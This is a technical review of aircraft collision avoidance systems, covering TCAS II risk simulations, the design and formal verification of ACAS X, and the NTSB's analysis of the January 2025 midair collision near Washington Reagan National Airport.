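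Manoeuvring opposite to an RA is more dangerous than not responding to it. In the earlier worked example at FL 360, aircraft A starts 100 feet above aircraft B and climbs in response to its RA. The two pass 825 feet apart if B stays level, but only 100 feet apart if B's crew climb in the same way instead of descending.

A crew that does not follow its RA can greatly reduce the protection of both aircraft. In Kuchar and Drumm's European simulations, the risk ratio was 2 per cent when both crews followed their RAs and 23 per cent when one did not respond. Espindle and colleagues, using the American model and TCAS version 7.0, found that one unresponsive crew increased unresolved risk from 1.30 to 5.36 per cent and induced risk from 0.31 to 4.49 per cent. Induced risk rose about fourteenfold because the responding aircraft may move towards one that has not moved out of the way.

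TCAS cannot easily correct this, because it would have to reverse its advice. Kuchar and Drumm explain that over Überlingen, the Tupolev's unit had to start any reversal, but it calculated the aircraft's future path as if the crew were following their RA to climb. It therefore predicted enough separation until the last few seconds, although the aircraft was descending. Even if the Boeing's unit had been responsible instead, the 100-foot condition would have blocked the reversal.

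ICAO's 1997 standards require the software to reduce the risk to 18 per cent or less when the other aircraft has no TCAS, but allow 32 per cent when it has TCAS and its crew ignore the RA. This supports ICAO's argument that an unresponsive crew with TCAS can be more dangerous to the other aircraft than a crew without it. Later simulations support the argument less clearly. In the European model, version 7.0 left a risk of 23.1 per cent in both cases, and version 7.1 left slightly less risk when the other crew was unresponsive than when the other aircraft had no TCAS.

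### What version 7.1 changed

Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar described the joint American and European analysis of the reversal problem, which tested the correction on several encounter models. Espindle and colleagues later tested version 7.1 as a whole, including the change to "Level off". They compared their results with earlier ones, which had covered only the reversal correction. Each cell gives the risk ratio before and after the change:

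| Encounter model | Both crews respond | One crew does not respond | Other aircraft has no TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE, United States | 2.3% → 2.3% | 9.0% → 7.7% | 9.3% → 9.8% |
| European | 2.0% → 2.0% | 23.1% → 20.2% | 23.1% → 22.1% |
| Lincoln Laboratory, United States | 1.61% → 1.59% | 9.85% → 9.61% | 12.46% → 12.29% |

As its designers intended, the correction helped most when one crew did not respond to their RA. The risk increased slightly in one case, when one aircraft was unequipped in MITRE's older model. In the newer American model, the risk decreased slightly in every case. If the unresponsive crew had followed their RA, the risk would have fallen far more, from 9.85 to 1.61 per cent, even with the old software.

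A change that helps on average can still cause NMACs in some encounters. Espindle and colleagues estimated that, with one unresponsive crew, upgrading from version 7.0 would prevent 187 NMACs per billion flight hours. Their text implies that it would also cause about 50 new ones, but their table gives six. The higher figure fits their overall rates better and still leaves a clear benefit. Kuchar and Drumm tested the reversal correction in encounters where one crew did not follow their RA. Where the correction changed the vertical gap, it prevented an NMAC in 22 per cent of cases and caused one in 2 per cent.

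### Testing the assumptions

The risk ratio for the same software varies widely with the traffic on which the encounter model is based. The European model used radar data from southern England and France, and 35 to 55 per cent of the aircraft in its close encounters flew level, depending on altitude, compared with 60 to 75 per cent in Lincoln Laboratory's American model. TCAS predicts an aircraft's path less accurately when the aircraft is climbing or descending. In the American model, its risk ratio against aircraft without TCAS was 10.8 per cent when those aircraft flew level and 16.1 per cent when they did not.

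Airspace with a lower risk ratio can still have more NMACs per flight hour. The American model had one encounter every 61 flight hours and the European model one every 432. With TCAS on both aircraft and correct responses, the American figures give about 0.8 NMACs per million flight hours, six times the European rate of about 0.13, even though the American risk ratio is lower.

The estimate also depends on how dangerous the airspace would be without TCAS. Suppose better air traffic control halved the number of NMACs in the ICAO panel's example from 100 to 50, but TCAS still induced four. If TCAS again left 7 per cent unresolved, those 3.5 would bring the total to 7.5, and the risk ratio would rise from 11 to 15 per cent even though flying had become safer. If there were only four NMACs to begin with, TCAS would cause about as many as it prevented. ACASA's researchers had no firm figure for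 the collision rate without TCAS, so they assumed three per 100 million flight hours, and they found that their result was very sensitive to this number.

Eyesight accounts for another part of the estimate. Lincoln Laboratory's simulator calculates a pilot's chance of spotting the other aircraft in each time step as

λ = βA / r²

where A is the visible area of the aircraft, r is its distance, and β depends on visibility, the number of pilots looking and whether they have had an alert. At half the distance, the chance is four times as high. Flight experiments support the values of β, but a sighting does not guarantee that the pilots will avoid the other aircraft. In ACASA's event tree, the risk ratio rises from 29.9 to 56.9 per cent if TCAS alerts prompt neither a sighting nor a call to the controller. Nearly two-fifths of the estimated benefit therefore depends on what people do with the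 warning, apart from following the RA. Given Hobbs's evidence on eyesight, this is probably the weakest part of the estimate for fast jets.

Imperfect tracking seems to matter less. In ACASA's simulations, missing altitudes, wrong distances and lost replies together, at rates the researchers considered extreme, raised the logic risk ratio only from 2.3 to 2.9 per cent. But these simulations covered only encounters in which both aircraft had TCAS and the pilots responded ideally.

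The standard models also leave out third aircraft. In 340,000 flight hours of European radar data, the ACASA project found only two encounters in which TCAS would have had to deal with several threats at once and give an RA. Such encounters are rare, but two cases are too few to estimate their risk.

Newer work has concentrated on pilots. Londner and Moss ran their model on almost four million simulated encounters and found that using an average response rate makes TCAS look better than it is. Even their higher estimate of the risk may be too low, because they calculated a separate response rate for only about a fifth of the weighted encounters and assumed that every pilot responded in the rest. They also assumed that every pilot who responded gave the standard response, but Kuchar and Drumm found that only 13 per cent of responses to climb RAs around Boston met that standard.

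Some large simulations stress-test TCAS and are not meant to estimate risk. Chludzinski (1999) analysed about two million encounters in which the FAA's technical centre had timed the manoeuvres to be as difficult as possible for TCAS. A test like this can reveal faults in the software, but the proportion of failures does not show how often TCAS would fail in service.

### Comparing simulation with real encounters

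The best evidence for simulation is that European researchers used it to find the reversal problem in early 2000, about a year before the near collision over Japan. Monitoring later identified ten cases in Europe, including Überlingen, in which one aircraft flew opposite to its RA, TCAS did not reverse its advice, and the aircraft collided or nearly did. Lincoln Laboratory found two similar events around Boston. In one, in April 2005, an aircraft with TCAS followed an RA to descend while another without TCAS also descended. TCAS reversed the advice only as they passed, 0.3 nautical miles apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

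Turning such events into a collision rate is harder. EUROCONTROL estimated that the problem might cause a collision in Europe every four years. In one calculation, it assumed that miss distances were spread evenly over a rectangle of 4,860 by 223 feet, so 4.6 per cent of the events would be NMACs. A white paper from MIT Lincoln Laboratory objected that the rectangle overstated the risk and that American radar data did not support an even spread.

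The American encounter model roughly matches real traffic in at least one important respect, the proportion of aircraft flying level below 18,000 feet. Espindle and colleagues examined 10,702 aircraft tracks from encounters with real RAs, mostly around busy airports, and found that 60 to 70 per cent of the aircraft below that altitude were flying level.

Individual encounters are harder to reproduce. The same researchers replayed 493 Boston encounters in which crews had received "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". In 254 of them, the simulated TCAS gave no RA in any of five attempts. Small errors in the radar tracks can change whether an aircraft crosses a threshold, so a replay of one incident is less reliable than a comparison over many encounters. Only 28 of the replays could be used to test the new "Level off" advice. The advice increased or preserved separation in 27 of them and caused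 no RAs with any of the 49 other aircraft nearby.

The American model differs most from the actual record in the number of collisions. It implies about 50 NMACs per million flight hours without TCAS, or five collisions if the one-in-ten rule holds. The actual collision rate for jet transports around 1970, long before TCAS, was only about 0.1 per million flight hours, according to Kuchar and Drumm's figures. Espindle and colleagues warned that airliners meet far fewer small aircraft than the average flight in their data, which explains part of the difference. The rest may come from collisions that pilots and controllers prevent in ways the model leaves out, or from too many near misses in the model. Either way, the model is better suited to comparing two versions of TCAS than to predicting how many collisions will happen.

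## ACAS X: computing the advice and trying to prove it safe

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 of TCAS contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate. TCAS II is a large collection of hand-written rules, and changing one can affect alerts in encounters that the rule's author never considered. In 2009 the FAA began formal research on a successor, ACAS X. Engineers specify which outcomes it should avoid and how aircraft are likely to move, and a computer works out the best advice for each situation. The results are stored in a table that equipment on the aircraft consults once a second.

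### Costs, probabilities and a table

The designers express their aims as penalties. A near midair collision (NMAC) has a very large penalty and an alert a small one, with further penalties for strengthening or reversing an advisory. The computer can then compare a small reduction in risk with the penalty for an extra alert.

The designers represent the encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and the action taken. In the airliner version, the state consists of the height difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the aircraft are close horizontally, and the previous advisory. The model assumes that the other aircraft accelerates up or down at random and that pilots take varying times to respond.

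The computer solves the model backwards from the moment of a possible collision, a method called dynamic programming. With k steps left, the expected cost of action a in state s is:

Qₖ(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Qₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

C is the immediate cost of the action, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and the last term is the cost of the best action available there. The sum covers every possible next state. The computer has already calculated the costs for the later step, so it doesn't have to trace every possible flight path.

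Suppose that two aircraft are either level with each other or safely apart in height. An NMAC costs 1,000, and each step with a climb advisory costs 10. Without an advisory, level aircraft have a 50 per cent chance of moving apart at each step. With one, they have a 90 per cent chance. Once apart, they stay apart. For level aircraft, the costs are:

| Steps left | Cost of waiting | Cost of a climb advisory | Best action |
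|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 | 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 110 | Climb |
| 2 | 0.5 × 110 = 55 | 10 + 0.1 × 110 = 21 | Climb |
| 3 | 0.5 × 21 = 10.5 | 10 + 0.1 × 21 = 12.1 | Wait |

With three steps left, waiting carries a slightly lower penalty than climbing, because the aircraft may move apart without an advisory and there is still time to act. If the designers cut the penalty for an advisory from 10 to 5, the best action at that point would be to climb. Much of the tuning of ACAS X consists of adjusting such numbers.

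The real table also delays some alerts. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explained that when two aircraft are at nearly the same height, it may be best to wait until it is clearer which will end up higher. TCAS has no such delay, and the result surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The real model may need as many as 10 million states, but in 2012 a desktop computer could solve it in about ten minutes, and the table took up about 300 megabytes. Manufacturers can update the logic by loading a new table, without rewriting the software.

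### Uncertain positions and ADS-B

The equipment can never measure the state exactly, so ACAS X keeps a set of possible states and weights each by its probability. It averages the penalty for each action over the set and picks the action with the lowest average. In the example above, with one step left, a climb advisory is worthwhile if the chance that the aircraft are level is more than 2.5 per cent. The method is limited because the computer builds the table as if the equipment will have exact measurements of the state at every later step.

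ACAS X adds some penalties during the flight, for example to prevent descents near the ground or advice that conflicts with a coordinated advisory. If there are several threats, it picks the action whose worst result against any of them is least bad.

The state also includes an estimate of whether the crew are following the previous advisory. This could help in an encounter like the one over Überlingen, where TCAS calculated the Tupolev's path as if its crew were climbing. But ACAS X, like TCAS, has no information about controllers' intentions, so it cannot predict an instruction that contradicts its advice.

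ADS-B gives ACAS X more precise positions and velocities than TCAS can measure. Some TCAS units use ADS-B to track distant traffic, but they switch to transponder replies well before an advisory. ACAS X can use ADS-B when choosing an RA, once it has checked the broadcast against a transponder reply. It therefore needs to interrogate other aircraft less often. If an aircraft broadcasts its position but has no transponder, ACAS Xa can give a TA about it but not an RA.

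### Versions for different aircraft

The designers use the same method for each version of ACAS X but change the costs, the available manoeuvres and the sources of position data:

| Version | Intended use | Direction of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Xa | Replacing TCAS II on airliners and similar aircraft | Vertical |
| Xo | Special procedures such as closely spaced parallel approaches | Vertical |
| Xu | Unmanned aircraft | Vertical and horizontal |
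| Xr | Helicopters | Vertical and horizontal |

Xo extends Xa. The crew select an aircraft, such as the one on the neighbouring approach, and Xo applies a different table to it while Xa protects against all other traffic. The designers also planned a passive version, Xp, which would rely on ADS-B broadcasts and suit light aircraft.

ACAS Xu and Xr add lateral manoeuvres, but Xa uses the same vertical advisories as TCAS. Turns are harder to coordinate than climbs and descents, where one aircraft should always go up and the other down. Two aircraft meeting head-on should turn in the same direction, for instance both to the right, whereas an aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way from it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* explains that Xu therefore has a second table for choosing the message to the other aircraft.

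### Where machine learning comes in

People specify the model and the costs for ACAS X, and a computer calculates the table from them. The table does not change in flight. The NTSB's description of the logic as "machine learning-based" is therefore misleading.

Machine learning plays a part in developing and testing ACAS X. Researchers fit the encounter models to radar data and have used automated optimisation to help set the penalties used to compute the advice. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to search for likely failures in ACAS X prototypes. Researchers have also trained neural networks as substitutes for the unmanned version's large tables.

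### The gains over TCAS II

The NTSB cited FAA studies in which ACAS Xa improved safety by 20 per cent and reduced alerts by 65 per cent. The safety figure comes from simulations that ran both systems on sets of real-world encounters. No airline uses Xa, so neither figure has been confirmed in airline operation.

The designers had earlier reported a larger safety gain. In Holland and colleagues' simulations, the risk ratio was 3.60 per cent with TCAS and 1.48 per cent with ACAS X, which is 59 per cent lower. The gain may have been larger because they used different encounters or because later versions of ACAS X gave up some safety to reduce the number of alerts, but the published figures do not show why.

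Early versions also show how hard the costs are to set. The first three of the nine versions in Holland and colleagues' study gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more advisories to climb or descend, which disrupt flights most. The designers then added a cost for advice that differed greatly from the aircraft's current vertical speed. The ninth version gave 28 per cent fewer of these advisories than TCAS. The version that Kochenderfer and colleagues tested in 2012 gave over a third more alerts than TCAS on parallel approaches, because the model did not include such approaches. Xo is meant to solve this problem.

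The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* estimated a safety benefit of 16 to 24 per cent over TCAS version 7.1 when pilots follow their RAs, and about 47 per cent when one pilot does not. The second figure matters more because many crews respond late or not at all. Better software would still not make up for a crew that ignores its RA. If the risk that Espindle and colleagues found for version 7.1 with one crew not responding were cut by 47 per cent, it would still be about three times the risk that remains when both crews respond.

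Developers also flew Xa through 279 scripted encounters in two test campaigns, and airline pilots then used it across the United States for nine months. These flights revealed problems with TAs and tracking that needed correcting. But flight tests are far too few to measure how often something as rare as a collision would occur.

### Proving when an advisory is safe

Unlike simulation, which can test only a sample of encounters, a mathematical proof covers every encounter that meets its assumptions. For *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the developers on a prototype of Xa. They modelled the encounter as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a new advisory.

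For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, meaning the set of starting states from which a crew that follows the advisory cannot have an NMAC. For a climb advisory in a head-on encounter, they considered the slowest response that still complies. The advisory is safe if, at every future time t, at least one of these conditions holds:

|r − vt| > 500 feet, or H(t) < h(t) − 100 feet

Here r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, v is the horizontal closing speed, H is the other aircraft's height, and h is the height of the pilot's own aircraft in the slowest permitted climb. Climbing faster only increases the vertical gap.

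The researchers used KeYmaera, a program for constructing and checking proofs, to prove that no NMAC can occur if every advisory meets this condition. They also derived equivalent formulas that a computer can check with simple arithmetic, without considering each future moment separately. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses these two forms as an example of how to prove that engineers can rewrite a model without losing its safety guarantee.

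The proof requires exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. It assumes that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed and vertical rate, so it does not cover one that is following its own RA. It also assumes that the aircraft receiving the advice does not turn, and that its pilot starts to comply within a set delay, accelerates at a quarter of g or more, and keeps following the advice.

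### What the check of the table found

The researchers then compared the safe regions with the prototype's advice at all 648.6 billion points in its table. Assuming a three-second delay, they found that 2.3 per cent were counterexamples, where the table's advice failed the test but another advisory would have passed. The other 97.7 per cent included points where no advisory passed, so not all of them were safe. Many of the points in the table represent situations that rarely occur, so these percentages do not measure how often ACAS X would give bad advice in flight.

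In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute towards another that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet a second. If neither changes course, the climbing aircraft passes about 1,000 feet above the other. But the table advises "Do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the aircraft pass only 67 feet apart vertically. The researchers traced the error mainly to the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and the developers began improving that estimate.

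Many counterexamples were less serious, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore extended the proof to advice that a second advisory could correct in time. This reduced the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. The highest figure is about 0.14 per cent of all the points.

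The remaining cases are more worrying. In one, both aircraft are descending, and the table's advice is for the lower one to maintain its descent. The pilot takes five seconds to respond and would not begin to follow a second advisory until seven seconds after the first. By then, neither a faster descent nor a climb can reliably prevent an NMAC, although an immediate climb advisory would have.

The researchers called the comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification, because they checked only the points in the table, and ACAS X interpolates between them. They also left out the penalties that ACAS X adds in flight. They suggested building the safe regions into ACAS X, for example by checking each advisory before the pilot hears it and replacing any that fails.

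### Intruders that manoeuvre, and neural networks

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, dropped the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. They treated the encounter as a game in which the two pilots make independent decisions that may interfere with each other. They proved that, from certain starting states, one pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents an NMAC, whatever the other does within set limits. Their model is closer to what happened at Überlingen, where one crew's response undermined the other's. But the proof requires an aircraft that can outmanoeuvre the intruder, and it does not show that ACAS X would recommend the right manoeuvre or that the pilot would fly it.

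The state for ACAS Xu's horizontal advice has seven variables, so the table is very large. A neural network can approximate the table in much less memory, but its advice may differ from the table's. Researchers have used formal methods to check a network's output over whole ranges of inputs. They can check, for instance, that it always advises an upward manoeuvre when one's own aircraft and the intruder are in level flight and the intruder is below. This work helped start the field of neural network verification.

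The different kinds of proof make these assumptions:

| Proof | One's own pilot | The intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Jeannin and colleagues (2015) | Follows each advisory after a limited delay | Flies straight at a constant speed and vertical rate |
| Jeannin and colleagues (2016) | Follows the first advisory and, if needed, a corrective one | Flies straight at a constant speed and vertical rate |
| Cleaveland and colleagues | Follows the advice and can outmanoeuvre the intruder | May manoeuvre within set limits |
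| Checks of a neural network's output | No assumption about the response | Has a position and speed within the tested range |

Checking the output alone cannot rule out a collision, because the check does not cover how the aircraft move after the advice. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) explores another way to shrink the tables, using diagrams made of branching yes-or-no tests. In principle, these diagrams can reproduce a table exactly, which would remove the approximation errors that make neural networks hard to trust.

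### Approved but not in service

RTCA, the American standards body, accepted the Xa standard on 20 September 2018. In its *SESAR Solution 11 A1 Contextual Note*, the SESAR Joint Undertaking expected airlines to begin adopting Xa voluntarily between 2020 and 2023. But Boeing and Airbus would not install equipment that they could not certify for European airspace, and Europe did not accept Xa until March 2025. ICAO had meanwhile added Xa and Xo to its standards in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10, Volume IV* (2022).

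The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS II designs in March 2022, but manufacturers may keep producing existing ones indefinitely. As of the NTSB's January 2026 report, no aircraft had an operational Xa system. In June 2026, AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* described Xa as approved in Europe but not deployed. ACSS planned to certify Xu in 2027 and Xr around 2029. The Xr standard was still unfinished in January 2026. ACSS's product manager did not expect Xa in service until between 2035 and 2040, because existing rules require it only on new aircraft types. A requirement to retrofit older aircraft could bring that date forward.

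## The January 2025 collision near Washington Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 64 people on the airliner and all three on the helicopter died. It was the deadliest aviation accident in the United States since November 2001, according to the NTSB press release *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The airliner had version 7.0 of TCAS II, which worked as designed. It warned the pilots of traffic 19 seconds before the collision but gave them no RA, because the airliner was too close to the ground.

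### From runway 1 to runway 33

The airliner, American Airlines flight 5342, was a CRJ700 regional jet arriving from Wichita, Kansas. The helicopter was a Black Hawk with the call sign PAT25. Its pilot was flying her annual evaluation with night vision goggles. An instructor sat beside her and a crew chief sat behind.

The airliner was approaching runway 1 from the south when the tower controller asked whether its crew could land on runway 33 instead. He wanted larger gaps between arrivals on runway 1 so that other aircraft could take off. The captain reluctantly accepted. The new approach took the airliner to the right of its original path and then left across the river. Helicopter Route 4, which had a maximum altitude of 200 feet, followed the river's east bank and passed beneath this approach.

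The NTSB's final report gives this sequence:

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 293 | The airliner's crew call the tower, and the controller offers runway 33 |
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter's crew about the airliner. The instructor reports it in sight and asks for visual separation, which the controller approves |
| 26 | The conflict alert starts in the tower |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter's crew whether they have the jet in sight |
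| 19 | "Traffic, traffic" sounds in the airliner |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter's crew to pass behind the jet |
| 15 | The instructor again reports an aircraft in sight and asks for visual separation, which the controller approves |
| 6 | The airliner levels its wings on the final approach |
| 1 | The airliner's pilots pull up sharply |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 278 feet |

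When the helicopter's instructor first reported the airliner in sight, it was 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aircraft approaching from the south in the dark. The NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified it. The controller had said that the jet was circling to runway 33, but radio reception in the helicopter was poor, and its cockpit recording includes the runway number but not the word "circling". The board thought the crew therefore did not realise that the airliner was heading for a different runway from the others.

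The controller's instruction to pass behind the jet might still have prevented the collision, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking, which blocked the words "two five pass behind that". The instructor seems to have misunderstood why the controller was asking about the jet. Six seconds before the collision, he asked the pilot to come left because they were out towards the middle of the river, and said he thought that was why the controller had asked.

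One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters on separate frequencies, so each crew could hear him but not the other crew. The airliner's crew heard him ask the helicopter, PAT25, about a CRJ, with the conflict alert sounding in the background, but they could not hear the replies from the helicopter's instructor. The controller never told the airliner's crew about the helicopter.

### Almost 80 feet above the route

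The helicopter was about 78 feet above the route's maximum altitude when it hit the airliner. More than two minutes earlier, the instructor had noticed that the helicopter was at 300 feet and asked the pilot to descend, and she had acknowledged 200 feet.

Army pilots used their pressure altimeters to stay within the route's altitude limit. The Army's check during a maintenance test flight allowed these altimeters to differ from the airfield's elevation by up to 70 feet, so an altimeter that passed could show 200 feet when the helicopter was at 270. The NTSB also linked some altimeter error to the wing-like mounts that carried the helicopter's external fuel tanks. The Black Hawk also had radar altimeters, which measure height above the surface and which the crew could have used to notice the difference.

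Even at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, the helicopter would have passed only about 80 feet below the point of the collision, which still counts as a near midair collision. Yet most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed believed that this limit kept them clear of aircraft landing on runway 33. FAA staff testified that the agency had not designed the routes to provide this separation. Controllers often told helicopters to wait when an aircraft was landing on runway 33, but no written procedure required them to do so.

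### Causes and contributing factors

The NTSB named five sets of causes:

- The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed it, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk.
- The air traffic system relied too much on visual separation to keep traffic moving.
- The helicopter's crew did not apply visual separation effectively.
- The tower team lost awareness of the situation under a high workload. They gave inadequate traffic information and no safety alerts, and had no process for assessing risk as it developed.
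- The Army had not made sure that its pilots knew how far their altimeters could be wrong, so the crew flew too high.

The limits of the alerting systems on both aircraft were only a contributing factor. The other contributing factors were the airport's unsustainable arrival rate, the Army's incomplete safety management system, poor sharing of safety data, and the FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations, including one on ADS-B In.

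This order of importance is reasonable. Better equipment might have prevented the collision, but the danger arose because the helicopter route and the approach path crossed with almost no vertical separation. The only protection there depended on the helicopter crew seeing the airplane at night or a controller making the helicopter wait.

### Why the airliner's crew received no RA

The airliner was 448 feet above the surface when its TA sounded, well below the 900-foot limit for RAs during a descent, so the system could not issue an RA however close the helicopter came. The TA sounded only about six seconds before the airliner would descend through 400 feet, where the spoken warning stops.

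The airliner's pilots, who were busy turning onto the final approach, did not mention the TA to each other. The traffic display may not have shown them where to look, because TCAS shows no direction for an aircraft that only the antenna under the fuselage detects. The flight recorder does not store this detail, so investigators could not establish what the display showed. PSA's simulators could not reproduce such an alert for training. Of five PSA pilots asked, only one knew the height below which TCAS gives no RAs.

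The rule that an RA takes precedence over a controller's instruction did not apply in Washington, because the airliner's crew received neither an RA nor an avoiding instruction from the controller. The Tupolev's crew over Überlingen had received both, and the two were contradictory. In both accidents, one controller was doing two jobs on two frequencies, intervened late and gave an avoiding instruction to only one of the two crews.

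Just above the inhibit altitude, TCAS normally gives an RA 15 seconds before the closest approach. If it had told the airliner's crew to climb then, and they had given the standard response, they would have begun to pull up with ten seconds left. The airliner, which was descending at roughly 480 feet a minute, would have been about 260 feet higher than it was when the collision happened. An RA could therefore have come early enough to help, but this rough calculation assumes that TCAS would have chosen a climb immediately.

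### Years of close passes

Controllers had worried about the crossing for more than a decade. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, a working group of tower controllers proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway and away from the runway 33 approach. Members recalled proposing the move again later, but investigators found no record of the proposals or a reply. One member remembered being told that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security.

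The group later asked the FAA to mark three places on the helicopter chart where the risk of collision was higher, including this crossing. The FAA's chart office declined because it used the term "hotspot" only for places on the ground. The agency also could not show that it had done the required annual reviews of the chart.

Data on the risk were plentiful. An FAA safety programme counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. That is about 13 a day. In 85 of these cases, about two a month, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

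The larger number may overstate the danger. Pilots may have been keeping apart by eye in many of these encounters, which the position data do not show, and a helicopter can pass 300 feet below an airliner while moving away from it. Still, 13 close passes a day mean that people in the system had come to treat them as normal, and misidentifying a few aircraft among so many could lead to a collision.

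Written reports are less complete, because many depend on someone choosing to file them:

| Source | Period | Reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots, voluntary | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers, voluntary | January 2011–August 2023 | 26 |
| Controllers, mandatory | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 |
| NASA's confidential system | 1988–2024 | 33 |

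The same event can appear in more than one system, so these counts cannot be added together. Several reports describe TCAS working well. In April 2024 an airliner crew on approach to runway 19 received an RA about a helicopter some 300 feet below, adjusted their descent and landed normally. The controller had not warned them. Other reports mention helicopters above their permitted altitude, controllers working both positions at once, and evasive manoeuvres on approach to runway 33, all of which were elements of the 2025 accident.

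Airliners cross Route 4 far below 900 feet on their way to runway 33, so TCAS cannot issue an RA there. RA records alone would therefore have been misleading, since they would have included helicopter encounters farther out on the approach but missed those closest to the runway. TAs do occur at that height, but only about 42 per cent of flights in the FAA programme's data recorded them.

The Army had even less information. Its database of near misses contained 24 events between October 2019 and February 2025, none of them near the airport. The brigade's pilots had submitted no hazard reports in the year before the accident.

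### What ADS-B In would have added

The NTSB used recorded position data to work out when an ADS-B In system would have alerted the airliner's crew. The first alert, "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending," would have come 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than the traffic advisory (TA). A second would have followed 35 seconds before the collision. The pilots would have known where to look from either alert, without having to study a display.

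The helicopter was not broadcasting its position by ADS-B Out. Army procedures allowed this for sensitive missions, which included training flights to mission sites, and incorrect transponder settings would have prevented the broadcast anyway. Investigators found that eight of the battalion's 25 helicopters had no recent history of ADS-B broadcasts. The airliner had no equipment to receive ADS-B, so fixing the helicopter's ADS-B Out alone would not have helped the airliner's crew. With ADS-B In, the airliner could have received the alerts even without the helicopter's own broadcasts, because the helicopter's transponder was answering radar and ground stations can rebroadcast the positions of such aircraft.

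The helicopter's pilots already had a version of this technology on their tablets, in an application that could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision, when the airliner was two miles ahead and 500 feet above. However, their helmets could not receive sound from the tablets, and Army pilots said that flying low along the routes was too demanding for them to watch the screens. The helicopter was also only nine feet above the height at which the application stops giving spoken alerts.

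The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, has said the collision would not have happened if both aircraft had had ADS-B In, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). The simulation supports a more cautious claim, because it showed when the alerts would have sounded but not whether the pilots would have found the right aircraft among the city lights. The equipment also gives no instruction to manoeuvre, and the FAA warns pilots not to use it to depart from a clearance. But nearly a minute's warning would have given either crew time to ask the controller about the other aircraft, which is probably a more reliable benefit than an earlier visual search.

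ACAS Xa would have improved the warning time by less, giving the airliner's crew a TA about eight seconds earlier than TCAS did. It still would not have issued an RA, because it has the same inhibit altitudes as TCAS.

### Simulating RAs nearer the ground

Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different equipment and lower limits for RAs. It ran each combination at least 100 times with varying errors in the surveillance data. Some runs used radar tracks and others used the NTSB's more accurate reconstruction of the flight paths, with positions at one-second intervals. The laboratory reported these reductions in the risk of an NMAC:

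| Equipment | Lowest height for RAs | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner with TCAS II | Lowered to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| Airliner with ACAS Xa | Lowered to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| Airliner with TCAS II, helicopter with ACAS Xr | Unchanged for the airliner | More than 50% |

The simulated pilots ignored TAs but followed every RA, starting five seconds after the first one and three seconds after any change. Real crews are much less consistent, especially on the parallel approaches that Londner and Moss studied. Many of the pilots on those approaches could see the other aircraft, so the airliner's crew might have responded better than they did. Even so, the laboratory's percentages are closer to an upper limit on what the equipment could achieve than to a forecast of its performance in airline service.

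These figures also apply only to this encounter, so a 90 per cent reduction here does not mean that a lower limit would prevent 90 per cent of collisions near the ground. The exact height of the limit matters. The airliner descended through 400 feet about 14 seconds before the collision, so a limit at that height would have left the system hardly any time to issue an RA, whereas a limit of 300 feet would have left RAs available almost until impact.

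The draft ACAS Xr design stops giving alerts below 200 feet, so in some runs it could not warn the crew. Route 4 had a maximum altitude of 200 feet, so a crew flying it correctly would have been at or below this cutoff. The accident helicopter would have benefited partly because it was too high. Lincoln Laboratory found that lowering the cutoff to 100 feet would significantly increase the benefit.

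### Whether to lower the inhibit altitudes

The limits were originally meant to prevent alerts about aircraft waiting on the ground, but Mode S transponders have weakened that reason. Wagner, presenting the NTSB's findings, argued that the limits for ACAS Xa could be lowered. The danger of flying into the ground need not prevent this, because the system could continue to withhold "Descend" at low heights while allowing "Climb". Allowing only "Climb" would help most when the other aircraft is below, as the helicopter was, and much less when it is above.

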